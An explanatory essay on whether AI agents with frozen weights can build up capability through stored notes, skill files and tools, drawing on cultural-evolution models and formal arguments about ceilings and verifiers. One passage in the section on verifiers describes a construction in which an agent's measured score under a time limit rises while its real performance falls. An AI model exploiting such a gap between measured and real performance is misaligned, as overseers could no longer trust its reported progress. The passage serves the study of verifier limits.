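# Can AI systems build up capability through external artifacts while their weights stay fixed?

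## What it means for a fixed model to accumulate capability

An AI system built on a large language model can get better at its work without any change to the model. Developers usually improve a model by training it further, but they can also leave it unchanged and give it a place to keep files, so that it can start each job by reading what it wrote during the last one. This is cheap and easy to undo. Human technology grew in a comparable way. As Derex (2026) points out in *Cumulative Culture*, no single person could invent a smartphone. People managed it by building on each other's work over generations. It is an open question whether an unchanging model can do something similar with its own files, and how far it could get.

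### Weights and the software around them

A language model is essentially a very large set of numbers, called weights. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes them as the strengths of the connections between nodes in a neural network. They largely determine how the model responds to a given input. Training adjusts the weights repeatedly to improve the responses, but ordinary use, such as answering a question, does not change them. A frozen model is one whose weights stay the same during the period under study.

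Within one session, a frozen model can use the text in its input, up to a limit called the context window. When the session ends, that text is gone unless something has saved it.

The harness does the saving. It is the software around the model that gives it tools, files, memory and instructions, and some papers call it a scaffold. A model in a harness that lets it take actions is an agent. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) represents an agent as a pair (θ, Σ), where θ is the weights and Σ is the harness, including its prompts, memory, tools and control logic. Improvement with a frozen model means that Σ changes from one step to the next while θ stays the same. Σ excludes the passing contents of a session, so a chatbot that picks up a user's preferences halfway through a conversation and loses them at the end has not improved in this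 sense.

Anything stored outside the weights that later runs can use is an artifact.

### One trip round the loop

Suppose a small firm has an agent convert its invoices every Friday from one accounting program's format to another's. On the first Friday, a clerk compares the converted total with the bank statement and finds that it is wrong, because the old program records refunds as positive numbers. The agent corrects the mistake and writes a short test script that adds up the converted invoices and compares the sum with the bank's figure. The harness stores the script in a folder with a one-line description of its purpose.

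A week later, a new run begins with the same weights, which hold no trace of the previous Friday. But the harness gives the model the list of stored files. The line about invoices matches the task, so the agent reads the script and runs it on the new batch. The script finds in seconds the kind of refund error that took the clerk an hour to find.

The steps in the loop are attempt, judge, write, store, retrieve, read and act. Much depends on the judging. In the example, the bank statement serves as a verifier, a test or checker that is separate from the writer's own opinion and determines whether a change is kept. Without it, the agent could easily have saved a script that checked for the wrong thing and repeated the error every later Friday.

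*Long-running Claude for scientific computing* (Mishra-Sharma, 2026) describes a real project of this kind. Mishra-Sharma, a researcher at Anthropic, had the AI company's model Claude write a program that predicts the statistical properties of the afterglow of the Big Bang. The agent kept a progress file across sessions, recording which approaches had failed and why, so that later sessions would not repeat them. The verifier was CLASS, an established program for the same calculation. For such work, Mishra-Sharma suggests instructing the agent to run its tests before saving any code and never to save code that breaks a test it used to pass. Over a few days, the new program's main outputs came to within one percent of those from CLASS.

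For a while, though, the agent tested its code at only one setting of the physical parameters, so the verifier could miss bugs that appeared at other settings. The project also shows only that one piece of software got better, not that the agent would do better on the next, unrelated piece.

### What agents leave behind

The simplest artifact is a note, such as a progress file, a list of mistakes, or a few remarks about a customer. The reader has to do a good deal of reasoning to work out what a note implies for the task at hand.

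A skill file is a written procedure that an agent loads when a task calls for it. In *SkillsBench*, a test of how much such files help, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe the usual format as a folder containing an instruction file called SKILL.md and, optionally, scripts, templates, reference material or worked examples. They counted about two million skills in community collections.

Tools and code, like the invoice script, require less from the model that uses them. A program gives the same result whether or not the model could have written it, provided the model calls it at the right moment and with the right input. Collections of solved examples require more, because the model has to work out how the earlier problems resemble its current one. The four kinds overlap in practice, and a single skill file may contain all of them.

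Artifacts are files, so they can also move between models, which makes it harder to tell whether a model built up a capability itself. An agent that improves after reading an expert's manual has gained from the expert's knowledge, and its improvement isn't evidence that it could have written the manual.

### Where the boundary lies

If the firm collected a year of its agent's scripts and a developer trained the next model on them, any gain from that training would come from changed weights and would not count as capability accumulated by a fixed model. The same applies when a supplier switches to a newer model while the customer's folder of notes stays the same. Some research systems deliberately combine changes to external artifacts with changes to weights. *SIA* (2026), for instance, describes a system that revises both its harness and its weights. Its overall improvement is weak evidence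 about frozen models until someone separates the two contributions.

One way to test whether a fixed model has gained capability is to remove its artifacts. *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory* (Xu, Dai and Zhang, 2026) compares stored text to a diary. A person has to think to look up a lesson written in a diary, but can use a lesson they have absorbed wherever it applies. An agent with frozen weights that loses its files has only the capability it started with, however long it has run. Xu and colleagues call it a category error to treat the growth of the files as learning by the model.

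They are right about the model, but they also accept that the model and its files together may improve substantially, and people who use such a system benefit from both. The capability in question is that of the model and its files together. In *Learning on the Job* (2026), an agent with frozen weights stored verdicts on its past work and corrections to it. With Mistral Large, it succeeded on the first try 2.6 times as often as a baseline that looked things up in a fixed collection of documents. It also solved 22 of 84 previously unsolved tasks.

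### One-off gain, accumulation and compounding

A store of artifacts might help once and then do nothing more, which is a one-off gain. It might produce accumulation, in which gains continue to add up as the store grows. Or it might produce compounding, which is accumulation in which earlier gains make later gains come faster. Here are invented scores for three agents, as the percentage of tasks solved in each of ten rounds:

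| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-off gain | 40 | 53 | 55 | 55 | 54 | 55 | 55 | 56 | 55 | 55 |
| Accumulation | 40 | 43 | 46 | 49 | 52 | 55 | 58 | 61 | 64 | 67 |
| Compounding | 40 | 41 | 42 | 44 | 46 | 49 | 53 | 58 | 65 | 74 |

An experimenter who measured only rounds 1 and 6 would find the same 15-point gain for the one-off and accumulating agents, and would rank the compounding agent last. Many experiments compare an agent's score with the store to its score without it. Li and colleagues did this with skill files that people had prepared, and the average pass rate on 87 tasks rose from 33.9% to 50.5%. That is a large gain, but a single comparison cannot show whether a second and third batch of files would have raised the pass rate further.

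Longer series are harder to label than the invented ones. *Memento-Skills* (2026) describes an agent that writes and revises its own skills over several rounds. The early rounds produced large gains because the library was sparse and the skills were rough. Later rounds produced small gains because most of the tasks within reach already had a suitable skill. A study that stopped after the early rounds would have reported accumulation.

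A fixed set of tasks can also hide compounding, because scores must level off as they approach 100%. To observe compounding for long, a researcher needs a measure that can keep improving, such as performance on increasingly hard tasks or the time and money each solution takes.

Compounding also requires artifacts that help the agent make better artifacts. The invoice script helps the agent process invoices but doesn't help it write the next script. Ren and colleagues distinguish skills that act on a task from meta-level skills, which act on the agent's own setup, for example by writing new tools or reorganizing its memory. If the firm's agent wrote a good guide to writing test scripts, it might write each later script faster and better. But the guide might also produce only a one-time improvement, so having a meta-level skill doesn't prove that capability is compounding.

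*What Does a Skill Actually Do?* (2026), a critical review of research on tools and skills, warns that the effects of individual skills do not add up to the effect of the whole library. It also asks researchers who make claims about costs to state whether they count the work of preparing the skills, and over how many uses they spread it. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *AlphaDiana*, a system for measuring agents, that an agent's running accuracy over a sequence of tasks varies with the difficulty of those tasks. If the easy tasks come last, an agent that has learned nothing will appear to improve.

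### The ratchet

The comparison with human culture goes back to the ratchet effect, which Tomasello, Kruger and Ratner (1993), in *Cultural learning*, used to explain why people have built up so much and other animals so little. People learn a practice from others fairly faithfully, then modify it to deal with something new, and the next learners acquire the modified version just as faithfully. Each modification "stays firmly in place in the group until further modifications are made", just as a ratchet turns one way and cannot slip back. The paper's example is the hammer, which grew more complex through prehistory and eventually led to the steam-driven pile driver.

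Tomasello and colleagues thought that the decisive difference lay in how people learn from each other. In the experiments they cite, children who watched someone use a tool copied the method, while chimpanzees learned that the tool was useful but used it in the same way whichever method they had seen. When a Japanese macaque began to wash potatoes, barely half of its group took up the habit in more than four years, and Tomasello and colleagues suspected that each of those had worked it out alone. They conceded that no single piece of their evidence was decisive. Chimpanzees raised by humans also complicate a simple division between species, because they imitated new actions about as well as two-year-olds.

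If this account is right, a culture's stock of skills and knowledge grows only while more is added than lost, so researchers set out to measure how much is lost. Fidelity is the share of a skill or body of knowledge that survives being passed on once. If apprentices retain nine-tenths of their master's tricks and each generation invents one new trick, the stock stops growing at ten, because each generation then loses one trick and gains one.

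Population size also matters, Derex explains, because a larger group produces more variants, gives learners more people to copy and is less likely to lose a skill altogether. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich put this argument into a formula in 2004, using the case of Tasmania, whose people are thought to have lost complex tools after their population changed. Such losses have drawn much attention because they are the clearest sign that cultural accumulation can reverse.

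Researchers disagree about how much faithful copying matters. Derex reports experiments in which loose copying was enough for improvement, at least with simple tools that anyone can work out how to make from the finished object. Faithful copying also preserves bad ideas as well as good ones. People get around this partly by copying whoever seems most successful, which helps filter out bad ideas, as a verifier does for an agent.

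### Copying a file and passing on a skill

AI agents still face the fidelity problem that apprentices face in learning from a master, even though computers can copy files without error. Exact copying doesn't help one agent put what it has learned into words, or help another turn those words back into successful action.

*Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (Liu, 2026) studies handoffs, in which one agent writes a text that replaces its experience and a successor continues from it. The tests use 56 small text games with hidden rules. An agent given a 300-character statement of the rules, written by the games' designer, succeeds almost every time. But when eight agents played in turn, each leaving the next a note of that length, the eighth did only as well as a single agent with its full history had done after two and a half to four games, depending on the model. A fresh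 agent that received the complete record did about as well as the one that had played the games. Since the rules fit in a note and one agent can use another's experience, the handoffs fell short mostly because the writers had not yet worked out the rules. The games are small and artificial, and Liu does not claim that losses of this size occur in real work.

Even a finished file may go unused or make performance worse. In *ContinualSkillBench* (2026), the older model GPT-4o built a larger library of skills than GPT-5.3-Codex but used it less often, because it tended to save narrow procedures that fitted one task. Li and colleagues had three agents write their own skill files before starting work, and all three scored 8 to 12 percentage points lower than they did without files. The solver overlooked some of the files, some had taken effort away from the task, and some stated errors as fact.

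Reading a skill file does not guarantee that it will help, either. Zhou and colleagues gave agents libraries of skills and found that accuracy rose in only 2 of 16 comparisons. In one of the others, the agent opened the mathematics skill file on every attempt at a set of science questions, and its accuracy fell. A mathematics guide may have been the wrong help for those questions, but in that case the agent needed to recognize the mismatch itself.

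Exact copying also lasts only as long as agents leave the file alone. Once each successor rewrites it, the content can change with every pass. Liu draws on the theory of iterated learning, which deals with chains in which each learner sees only the previous learner's output. The theory predicts that the content will drift toward what the learners already expected. For a language model, that is the model's prior, meaning what it would write about a subject without the inherited artifact. A note that has drifted all the way to the prior may still read well, but it will add nothing. Comparing untouched files would always show 100% fidelity, so a researcher who wants to measure fidelity between agents has to compare what one agent could do with what its successor can do.

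## Mathematical models of how skills build up and get lost

The example of the apprentices, whose stock of tricks stopped growing at ten, left out the number of apprentices and whether the next generation could tell which of them was best. Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, put both into one equation. He devised it to show that the losses in Tasmania could have happened without any change in people's mental abilities, but it applies to any skill that people learn by imperfect copying.

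### Henrich's model, step by step

In one model, N people all practise the same skill, such as making fishing nets. A person's skill level, z, might stand for the strength of their nets. Each of the N learners in the next generation tries to copy the best net-maker of the previous generation.

Copying is biased downwards and noisy. The most common result falls short of the best net-maker by an amount α. Results also scatter by an amount β, and a few learners, through luck or a successful experiment, end up better than the person they copied. Henrich describes the results with a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long upper tail. Because of that tail, the average copy is better than the most common copy by 0.577β, so the average learner falls short of the best net-maker by α − 0.577β.

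But the learners started from the best person, who was well above average. In a Gumbel population, the best of N people can be expected to stand β ln N above the average, where ln is the natural logarithm. The change in average skill from one generation to the next is this head start minus the average copying loss:

Δz = β ln N − (α − 0.577β) = −α + β(0.577 + ln N)

If the result is positive, the skill improves, and if it is negative, the skill decays. Setting it to zero gives the critical population size:

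N* = exp(α/β − 0.577)

With only one person to copy, ln N is zero, and the learner ends up less skilled than that person. As the number of people grows, the best of them is further ahead, and eventually that lead exceeds the loss from copying.

Scatter, though a kind of error, helps in this model because the next generation copies only the best result. Nobody has to understand why one net is stronger than another. Derex notes that it is still an open question how far real cultural improvement also depends on people reasoning about causes.

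The right-hand side of the equation doesn't depend on how skilled the population already is, so a population above the threshold gains the same amount every generation. In this model, skill can accumulate but not compound.

### The threshold in numbers

With α = 7 and β = 1, the critical size is exp(6.423), or about 616 learners. The table gives the change in average skill per generation for populations of different sizes, with α = 7 and α = 3.5.

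| Learners (N) | Change with α = 7 | Change with α = 3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | −4.12 | −0.62 |
| 100 | −1.82 | +1.68 |
| 1,000 | +0.48 | +3.98 |
| 10,000 | +2.79 | +6.29 |

Each row has ten times as many learners as the one above it, but the change rises by only 2.3, which is β times the natural logarithm of ten. Halving the copying loss adds 3.5 at every population size and cuts the threshold from 616 learners to about 19. Increasing the population alone would produce the same gain only if it became 33 times as large. Doubling the scatter would also cut the threshold to about 19, because the threshold depends only on the ratio of α to β.

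With α = 7 and β = 1, only about one copy in 1,100 is better than the original. A village with 100 learners would wait about eleven generations for a better copy, and would usually lose that improvement long before the next one. Henrich uses this to explain why useful skills might not return for thousands of years. People may have reinvented them repeatedly, but in groups too small to keep them going.

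The model also predicts that a shrinking population will lose its hardest skills first. Suppose a second skill is harder to copy, with α = 8.5, so that it needs about 2,760 learners to avoid decline. If the population falls from 4,000 to 1,000, the easier skill keeps improving, though more slowly, while the harder one starts to decline.

These values are only illustrations. Henrich hoped that experimental archaeologists would one day estimate α and β for real tools.

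### Objections and replies

Henrich chose the Gumbel distribution partly because it makes the algebra easy. *Cumulative Cultural Evolution and Demography* (Vaesen, 2012) replaced it with a normal distribution, or bell curve, and found that larger populations could still sustain harder skills. The effect was weaker because a normal distribution produces fewer extreme successes. For the same spread as in the example above, going from 100 learners to 1,000 raises the best person's lead by 2.3 with a Gumbel distribution but only by about 0.9 with a normal one.

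Vaesen judged the difference too subtle to overturn Henrich's account of Tasmania, but it greatly changes the threshold. With the same average loss and spread as before, switching to a normal distribution raises the critical size from 616 learners to more than two million. So the model gives good reason to think that having more learners helps, but its thresholds are of little use until someone has measured the distribution.

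A second objection is that the model assumes everyone finds and copies the best person. Real learners may copy their parents, the majority or whoever is nearby. Vaesen points out that the assumption was cautious for Henrich's purpose, because a skill that decays even when everyone copies the best person will decay faster when they choose badly. But when the model is used to predict improvement, the same assumption overstates what a growing population would gain. This problem also applies to using the model to predict progress in AI agents.

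Henrich had already considered a mixed case, in which a fraction p of learning comes from the best person and the rest from parents. The change in skill is then p times what it would be if everyone learned only from the best person, so learning from parents slows both progress and decay but doesn't change the threshold. Henrich, Boyd and colleagues cited this result in 2016 in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, replying to a later round of criticism. They also cited evidence that infants, children and adults use signs of skill and success to choose whom to learn from, and listed models that lead to similar predictions with other distributions, separate traits and social networks.

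The reply is convincing on how people learn, but less so on the threshold staying the same. If p is zero, Henrich's equation gives no change, so it assumes that nothing is lost when children learn from their parents. If children lost as much when copying their parents as when copying anyone else, only those who copied the best person could carry the skill forward. If half of the learners did so, the population in the example would need roughly 1,230 people instead of 616. This fits with Premo's (2016) point, in the notes to the simulation *Effective population size and cultural evolution*, that the effect of N in Henrich's model comes from the absolute number of learners who try to copy the most skilled person.

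Researchers also disagree about what the models should measure. In *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture*, Querbes, Vaesen and Houkes (2014) found that the link between population and culture depends on how a model defines complexity, and that population size can matter much less than it does in Henrich's equation.

### Fidelity and the number of teachers

Henrich's equation describes how a single skill gets better or worse. Other models deal with skills that a person either has or lacks, and in these, whether skills build up or get lost depends mostly on the fidelity with which people copy them.

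*One cultural parent makes no culture* (Enquist, Strimling and colleagues, 2010) has the simplest model. Here p is the chance that a learner picks up a skill from a teacher who has it. If each learner has one randomly chosen teacher, the share of people with the skill is multiplied by p every generation. At p = 0.9, which Enquist and colleagues consider rare even among humans, a skill that everyone once had is held by 35% of people after ten generations and 12% after twenty. Trying again with the same teacher slows the decline but cannot stop it, because some learners have a teacher who never acquired the skill.

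Having several teachers changes the outcome. If each learner tries once with each of n random teachers, the share x in the next generation is

1 − (1 − px)ⁿ

and the skill can persist if p times n is greater than one. With two teachers, a fidelity just above 0.5 is enough. At p = 0.6, the skill settles at about 56% of the population. With ten teachers, a fidelity of only 0.23 can keep it at 90%.

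People can also make up for losses by working a skill out for themselves. But to hold a skill at 90% of the population with one teacher and p = 0.9, nearly half of those who failed to learn it would have to discover it alone, which is plausible only for skills that are easy to learn without a teacher.

Enquist and colleagues also consider learners who can always find someone with the skill, without effort. The share of people with the skill then immediately reaches 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ and stays there. With one attempt at p = 0.9, a tenth of each generation fails to learn, but this does not make the next generation less likely to learn. They thought this case might be unrealistic and used it as an upper limit, but it is a fairly good description of a file that anyone can open.

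Lewis and Laland (2012), in *Transmission fidelity is the key to the build-up of cumulative culture*, simulated a whole stock of skills. Each group began with two of ten possible basic traits and went through 5,000 events. At each event, the group invented a basic trait, combined two traits, modified one, or lost one. Less useful traits were more likely to disappear. Lewis and Laland varied the probabilities of the four kinds of event and ran each setting ten times.

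Culture built up only when at most half of the events were losses, and it became much richer when losses fell from 50% to 40% of events. The loss rate alone accounted for 75% of the variation in a combined score for the number, complexity and usefulness of traits. The rate of combination accounted for 30% in a separate analysis, and the rate of invention had no significant effect.

The threshold of one half is partly arithmetic, since a group that loses a trait in most events must end up with fewer traits. Lewis and Laland therefore ran further simulations in which the four rates varied independently, and the strongest effects all still involved loss. However, their loss rate is only a stand-in for fidelity. They also left out population size and individual learners, so their result doesn't show whether fidelity matters more than population size.

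Once losses were under control, growth depended on how the group created new traits. Lewis and Laland compared two settings in which 40% of events were losses, assuming that groups with more traits also go through more events in a given time. In the first, invention made up 30% of events, combination 10% and modification 20%, and the number of traits levelled off. In the second, the shares were 10%, 20% and 30%, and the number grew exponentially. There were only ten basic traits to invent, so lasting growth had to come from combining and modifying existing traits. Together, these made up 30% of events in the first setting, which was less than the share of losses, and 50% in the second, which was more.

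Low loss was also a drawback when groups modified traits often, because they accumulated many poor variants and no best approach took over.

### The cost of learning what is already known

In the models so far, a large stock of knowledge is no harder to pass on than a small one. But a physics student today has more to learn than one in Newton's time. *Variable Cultural Acquisition Costs Constrain Cumulative Cultural Evolution* (Mesoudi, 2011) cites evidence that the most productive age for major scientific and technological advances rose from about 32 in 1900 to about 38 in 2000, and that longer training accounts for the rise.

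Mesoudi first altered Henrich's equation so that the copying loss grows with the skill already accumulated. Instead of α, each generation loses α times the current average skill. Progress now slows as skill rises, and it stops where the loss equals the gain:

maximum skill = β(0.577 + ln N) / α

With N = 100, α = 0.2 and β = 0.05, skill in Henrich's original equation rises by about 0.06 per generation without limit. In Mesoudi's version, it levels off at about 1.3. Halving α doubles that ceiling, while doubling it by increasing N would require a population of almost 18,000.

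In a second model, each learner has a fixed amount of effort. In one version, that amount is 1,000 units, copying a trait takes 5, and each attempt to invent one takes 10. About half of the possible inventions are useless. The traits form a sequence, as in mathematics, so nobody can learn a later one without the earlier ones. A learner who inherits 100 traits uses 500 units to copy them, which leaves enough for 50 attempts at invention. Inheriting 190 traits leaves enough for five attempts, and inheriting 200 leaves none.

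In this model, a larger population helps only up to a point. Each step in the sequence has 100 possible versions, so once there are about 100 people, somebody will probably find the best one. Learners who could pick the best available version of every trait stopped benefiting from a larger population at about that size. Learners who copied everything from the single most successful person did less well, and their benefit levelled off at around 1,000 people. They also inherited that person's bad traits, which nobody could later replace because other traits had been built on them.

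Mesoudi then let accumulated knowledge reduce the effort needed to copy and to invent, as the printing press or a new laboratory method might. Complexity rose slowly, took off, and then flattened. The take-off was compounding, because earlier gains made later ones easier. It ended because the effort needed for either activity could not fall below one unit. Mesoudi set this minimum because accumulation would otherwise have continued without limit.

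### What the parameters mean for AI agents

Suppose the firm with the invoice agent now runs many agents with the same frozen weights. Each reads the best guide so far to converting invoices, converts a batch, and writes its own version of the guide. The firm checks the results against the bank statement and gives the best version to the next round of agents.

Here α is what gets lost in writing and using the guide. The writer may leave out the key trick, or the reader may miss it or apply it to the wrong invoices. The weak handoffs in Liu's chains of agents correspond to a large α.

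β is the variety among the agents' attempts. The firm might increase it by adding randomness to the model's output, giving the agents different instructions or letting them use different tools. Variety is useful only if the firm can tell which attempt was best. Henrich's learners recognize the best net-maker without fail, so his equation has a perfect verifier built into it. If the firm chose guides at random, the term β ln N would disappear, leaving only the average copying loss.

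N is the number of independent attempts to improve on the best guide, excluding agents that only follow it. N may be the cheapest quantity to increase, since a firm can pay for more runs, but it is the one that enters the equation as a logarithm, so each additional attempt adds less than the one before.

For an agent, the effort of learning corresponds to the effort of finding and reading the right files. The context window is a budget much like Mesoudi's, because everything the agent reads leaves less room for the work itself. But an agent can run a program without learning every step that led to it, whereas Mesoudi's learners must acquire the whole sequence. His ceiling should therefore matter less for a well-tested script than for notes that make sense only together. The agent still has to find the right script, which may become harder as the store grows.

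The models that count separate skills can also be applied to a store of files. Lewis and Laland's results suggest that growth will level off if agents keep writing new skill files from scratch, and is more likely to compound if they combine and improve earlier files. Advice may also survive a long chain of agents only because each agent would have thought of it anyway. The AI model's prior would then have the same role as the people who rediscover a skill alone.

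This comparison is an analogy. The agents' attempts may not follow a Gumbel distribution, and a threshold of 616 net-makers does not mean that a firm needs 616 agents.

### Where the analogy breaks down

The largest difference is that a computer can keep an exact copy of the best version. In Henrich's model, the chance that an apprentice copies a skill exactly is zero. When the best net-maker dies and no apprentice has matched her, that level of skill is lost. But if this week's guides are all worse than last week's, the firm can go back to last week's.

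That one change removes the threshold. In an example with α = 7 and β = 1 again, a perfect verifier replaces the stored guide only when a new one is better. With 100 attempts per round, the quality of the best guide rises by about 0.09 a round on average, whereas 100 net-makers would lose 1.8 a generation. With 1,000 attempts, it rises by about 0.74. Progress can be very slow, but quality never declines. While successes are rare, the average gain is roughly proportional to the number of attempts.

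Each agent that reads the guide may still fall short of it. But the next agent reads the same guide, so the shortfalls do not build up, just as they do not for learners who can always find someone with the skill.

This protection depends on the firm keeping the old version and judging the new one correctly. If each agent overwrites the guide with its own account, the threshold returns. If the verifier is unreliable, a poor guide with a lucky score can replace a good one. Exact storage also doesn't help when the accounting program changes and the best guide becomes outdated.

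The other big difference, which makes agents look worse, is that a thousand runs of one model are not a thousand independent learners. They share the same weights, and often the same instructions and guide, so they may all try the same thing and make the same mistake. If 1,000 runs vary only as much as 100 independent attempts would, a gain of 0.48 per generation in Henrich's original equation becomes a loss of 1.8.

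Accounting for correlation between attempts by reducing N can understate the problem. If the quality of attempts is normally distributed and any two attempts have a correlation of 0.75, the best attempt's expected lead over the average is half what it would be for independent attempts with the same spread. The lead is halved whether there are ten attempts or ten thousand, so correlation acts more like a smaller β than a smaller N. Experiments are needed to measure how strongly real agents' attempts are correlated.

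Henrich's equation also assumes no limit on how good a lucky copy can be, because it uses a Gumbel distribution, whose upper tail never ends. A better guide may lead a frozen model to try things it would not have tried before. But if none of the guides it can write would lead it to a particular improvement, running more copies of the model will not help.

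## Formal arguments about the ceiling of a fixed model

If a frozen model can write only some of the guides, tools and programs that would help it, its progress must eventually stop. In *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026) give a short formal version of this argument for coding agents that revise their own work. They conclude that frozen weights imply an eventual ceiling, but do not imply that progress slows steadily on the way there.

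### Why gains on a bounded score must shrink

The argument starts from a score with a maximum, such as the share of tests that a program passes. Let V₀ be the score at the start, B the maximum and ηₜ the gain in round t. If no round lowers the score, then

η₁ + η₂ + η₃ + … ≤ B − V₀

An agent that starts at 40% has 60 points left to gain. At most six rounds can each add ten points, and at most sixty can each add one. Over enough rounds, its gains must shrink towards zero.

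We can infer little from this about when gains must stop growing. As the invented compounding agent went from 40% to 74%, its gains rose from 1 point to 9 points a round, yet it used only 34 of the 60 points available. Its gains could keep growing by a quarter each round for two more rounds before the 100% limit stopped that growth.

The other half of the argument is that a score with no maximum eventually passes any limit if every round adds at least some fixed amount. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues connect both halves to the set of changes an agent can reach, such as all the patches it could write for a program. They argue that the gains must shrink if that set stays fixed, but not necessarily if it keeps growing.

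Shrinking gains do not prove that there is a ceiling. If successive rounds add gains of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the gains shrink towards zero, but their total grows without limit. The growth is slow, and the total takes more than 12,000 rounds to reach ten.

### Two unproved assumptions

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues make two assumptions to apply this to a frozen model. One is that rewriting the harness can extend the set of reachable changes without changing the weights. In their example, an agent stuck on a test that fails unpredictably writes a script that isolates the test, and can then check patches it could not check before.

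The other assumption is that the weights fix a ceiling, V*(W), which is the best quality the model can reach with any harness it can construct. If both assumptions hold, gains may stay level or even grow while the harness improves, but they must eventually shrink toward zero as quality levels off at or below V*(W). Only a change to the weights or the model's architecture can then raise the ceiling.

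The paper does not prove or measure either assumption. Its algebra passed a computer check, but such a check cannot show that the algebra describes real agents.

The first assumption is easy to believe, since a calculator extends what people can do without changing their brains. The second is harder to assess because it is trivially true for any score that stops at 100%, where the agent's ceiling might be 100% itself. It matters only if the ceiling is well below the maximum or the score has no maximum, and the theory provides no way to work out where the ceiling is.

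### Four rounds of fixing bugs

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues also gave an agent four rounds to fix each of 55 problems from SWE-bench Lite, a public collection of real issues in open-source software. They tested two Anthropic models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and the stronger Claude Sonnet, with three kinds of feedback between rounds. They ran each combination of problem, model and feedback five times, for 1,650 runs in all. After each round, they ran the software's own tests and recorded the share that passed. The table shows the average gain in the best score so far.

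| Model | Round 1 to 2 | Round 2 to 3 | Round 3 to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.097 | 0.036 | 0.033 |
| Claude Sonnet | 0.156 | 0.068 | 0.029 |

The gains shrank, as the theory predicts for a fixed set of reachable changes. But two features of the experiment could have produced this pattern even if there were no ceiling.

First, the average gain included tasks the agent had already solved, which could only add zeros, and the remaining tasks were harder. When the agent knew which tests still failed, the number of Sonnet's attempts with room to improve fell from 113 to 49 out of 275. That drop alone could more than halve the average gain. Second, the loop stopped as soon as a task passed, so successful attempts skipped the remaining rounds. The figures therefore do not measure the effect of four full rounds on a fixed set of tasks.

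Three gains are also too few to show the shape of the curve. Haiku's last two gains are almost equal, and if later gains had stayed near that level, their total would grow without limit. Sonnet's gains fall by more than half each time, and if that continued, their total would be finite. In either case, a pass rate must level off because it can't exceed 100%.

The experiment kept the harness the same and gave the agent no store to carry from one task to the next. It tested repeated revision of one piece of work, so it provides no evidence on whether a growing store extends what a model can do.

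### A frozen model can run any program

There is a strong argument that frozen weights impose no final ceiling on what a system can compute. Schuurmans (2023), in *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, starts from the fact that a model on its own is limited. If it reads inputs of limited length and always responds to the same input in the same way, it is equivalent to a machine with a fixed number of states, and no such machine can do every calculation.

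An external memory removes that limit. Schuurmans connected the language model Flan-U-PaLM 540B to a simple store of named values. In each cycle, a small program fetched the next prompt from the store, gave it to the model and saved the values in the model's answer. With the right prompts and no change to the weights, the system could simulate a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program if it has enough time and memory.

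In *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding*, Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans (2026) used the model's own growing output as memory instead of a separate store. They found a prompt with which a version of Meta's Llama 4 correctly carried out all 1,857 rules of a universal system. Untrained networks with random weights could do the same once the researchers had trained a translator for the input and output symbols.

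If a frozen model can run any program, some harness would make it run the best possible program for any task. An agent with access to an ordinary computer doesn't need these constructions, because it can write a program and have the computer run it.

But this argument has limited practical value, because it also holds for random networks. An untrained network can in principle compute the same things as a leading model, yet it is useless for fixing bugs. Lewandowski and colleagues conclude that training improves programmability, which is how easily someone can find a prompt that produces the behaviour they want. The constructions also require unlimited memory, unlimited time and a correct response at every step.

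### Finding, checking and affording improvements

Even if a perfect invoice program exists and a frozen model could run it, the agent might never find it. The crudest search tries every possible program, starting with the shortest and gradually giving each more time to run. With a perfect verifier and no deadline, even a weak agent would eventually find any program that passes if it ran this search. But there are about 10²⁴¹ possible programs of just 100 bytes, far too many to try in practice.

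Weights matter because they lead a model to promising candidates early, and good artifacts can do the same by recording which approaches work. This largely reconciles the two arguments. V*(W) makes most sense as a limit on what a model can find within a search budget, because with unlimited search and a perfect verifier, weak and strong models would have the same ceiling.

Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, prove that if candidates can be any program, no verifier that always reaches a decision can accept every real improvement and reject every false one. They construct a program that runs the verifier on the program's own code, then fails at its task if the verifier accepts it and succeeds if the verifier rejects it, so the verdict is wrong either way.

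A time limit and a finite list of candidates avoid this problem, because the verifier can test every candidate up to the limit. The guarantee then covers only the score within the time limit, which can rise while real performance falls. In a ten-task version of a construction by Moser and colleagues, an agent starts out solving all ten tasks, but too slowly to count, so its measured score is 0. Each update lets it solve one task within the limit but makes it fail another, so the measured score rises by 1 and the verifier accepts the update. After five updates the measured score is 5, but the agent solves only five tasks instead of ten.

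An occasional test with a longer time limit would reveal the loss. The theorem is also a worst-case result, so it does not rule out good verifiers for particular kinds of work. It does not apply to a verifier that consults people.

An agent that can find and check a solution may still take too long to do so. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (Lu, 2026) describes an agent that keeps a table of answers it has already worked out. The table can grow forever, so the agent can answer more and more questions immediately. This makes the agent more capable when time is limited, even though nothing new becomes computable, because it could have worked out each answer slowly from the start.

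### Information from outside

Lu's theory also helps define what has to stay fixed in a study of a fixed model. Lu starts with a declared resource, which means all the answers available to the system, and considers which yes-or-no questions a computer could always settle by using them. That set of questions stays the same even if an agent rewrites its solver, its tests and its method of improving itself. Adding a fixed, finite file doesn't change it either. Lu stresses that this places no limit on practical gains.

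If the agent gets access to a new source of answers, that source becomes part of the resource. Freezing the model therefore doesn't by itself keep the resource fixed, because the agent may also learn from test results, documents, people or other models.

Sometimes an agent lacks a fact rather than a calculation. Suppose a customer has privately chosen one of two date formats, and nothing available to the agent depends on that choice. The agent can't guarantee the right format by reasoning or rewriting, but the customer can supply it in a single message, and the agent can store the answer permanently. The clerk's correction gave the invoice agent the same kind of outside information.

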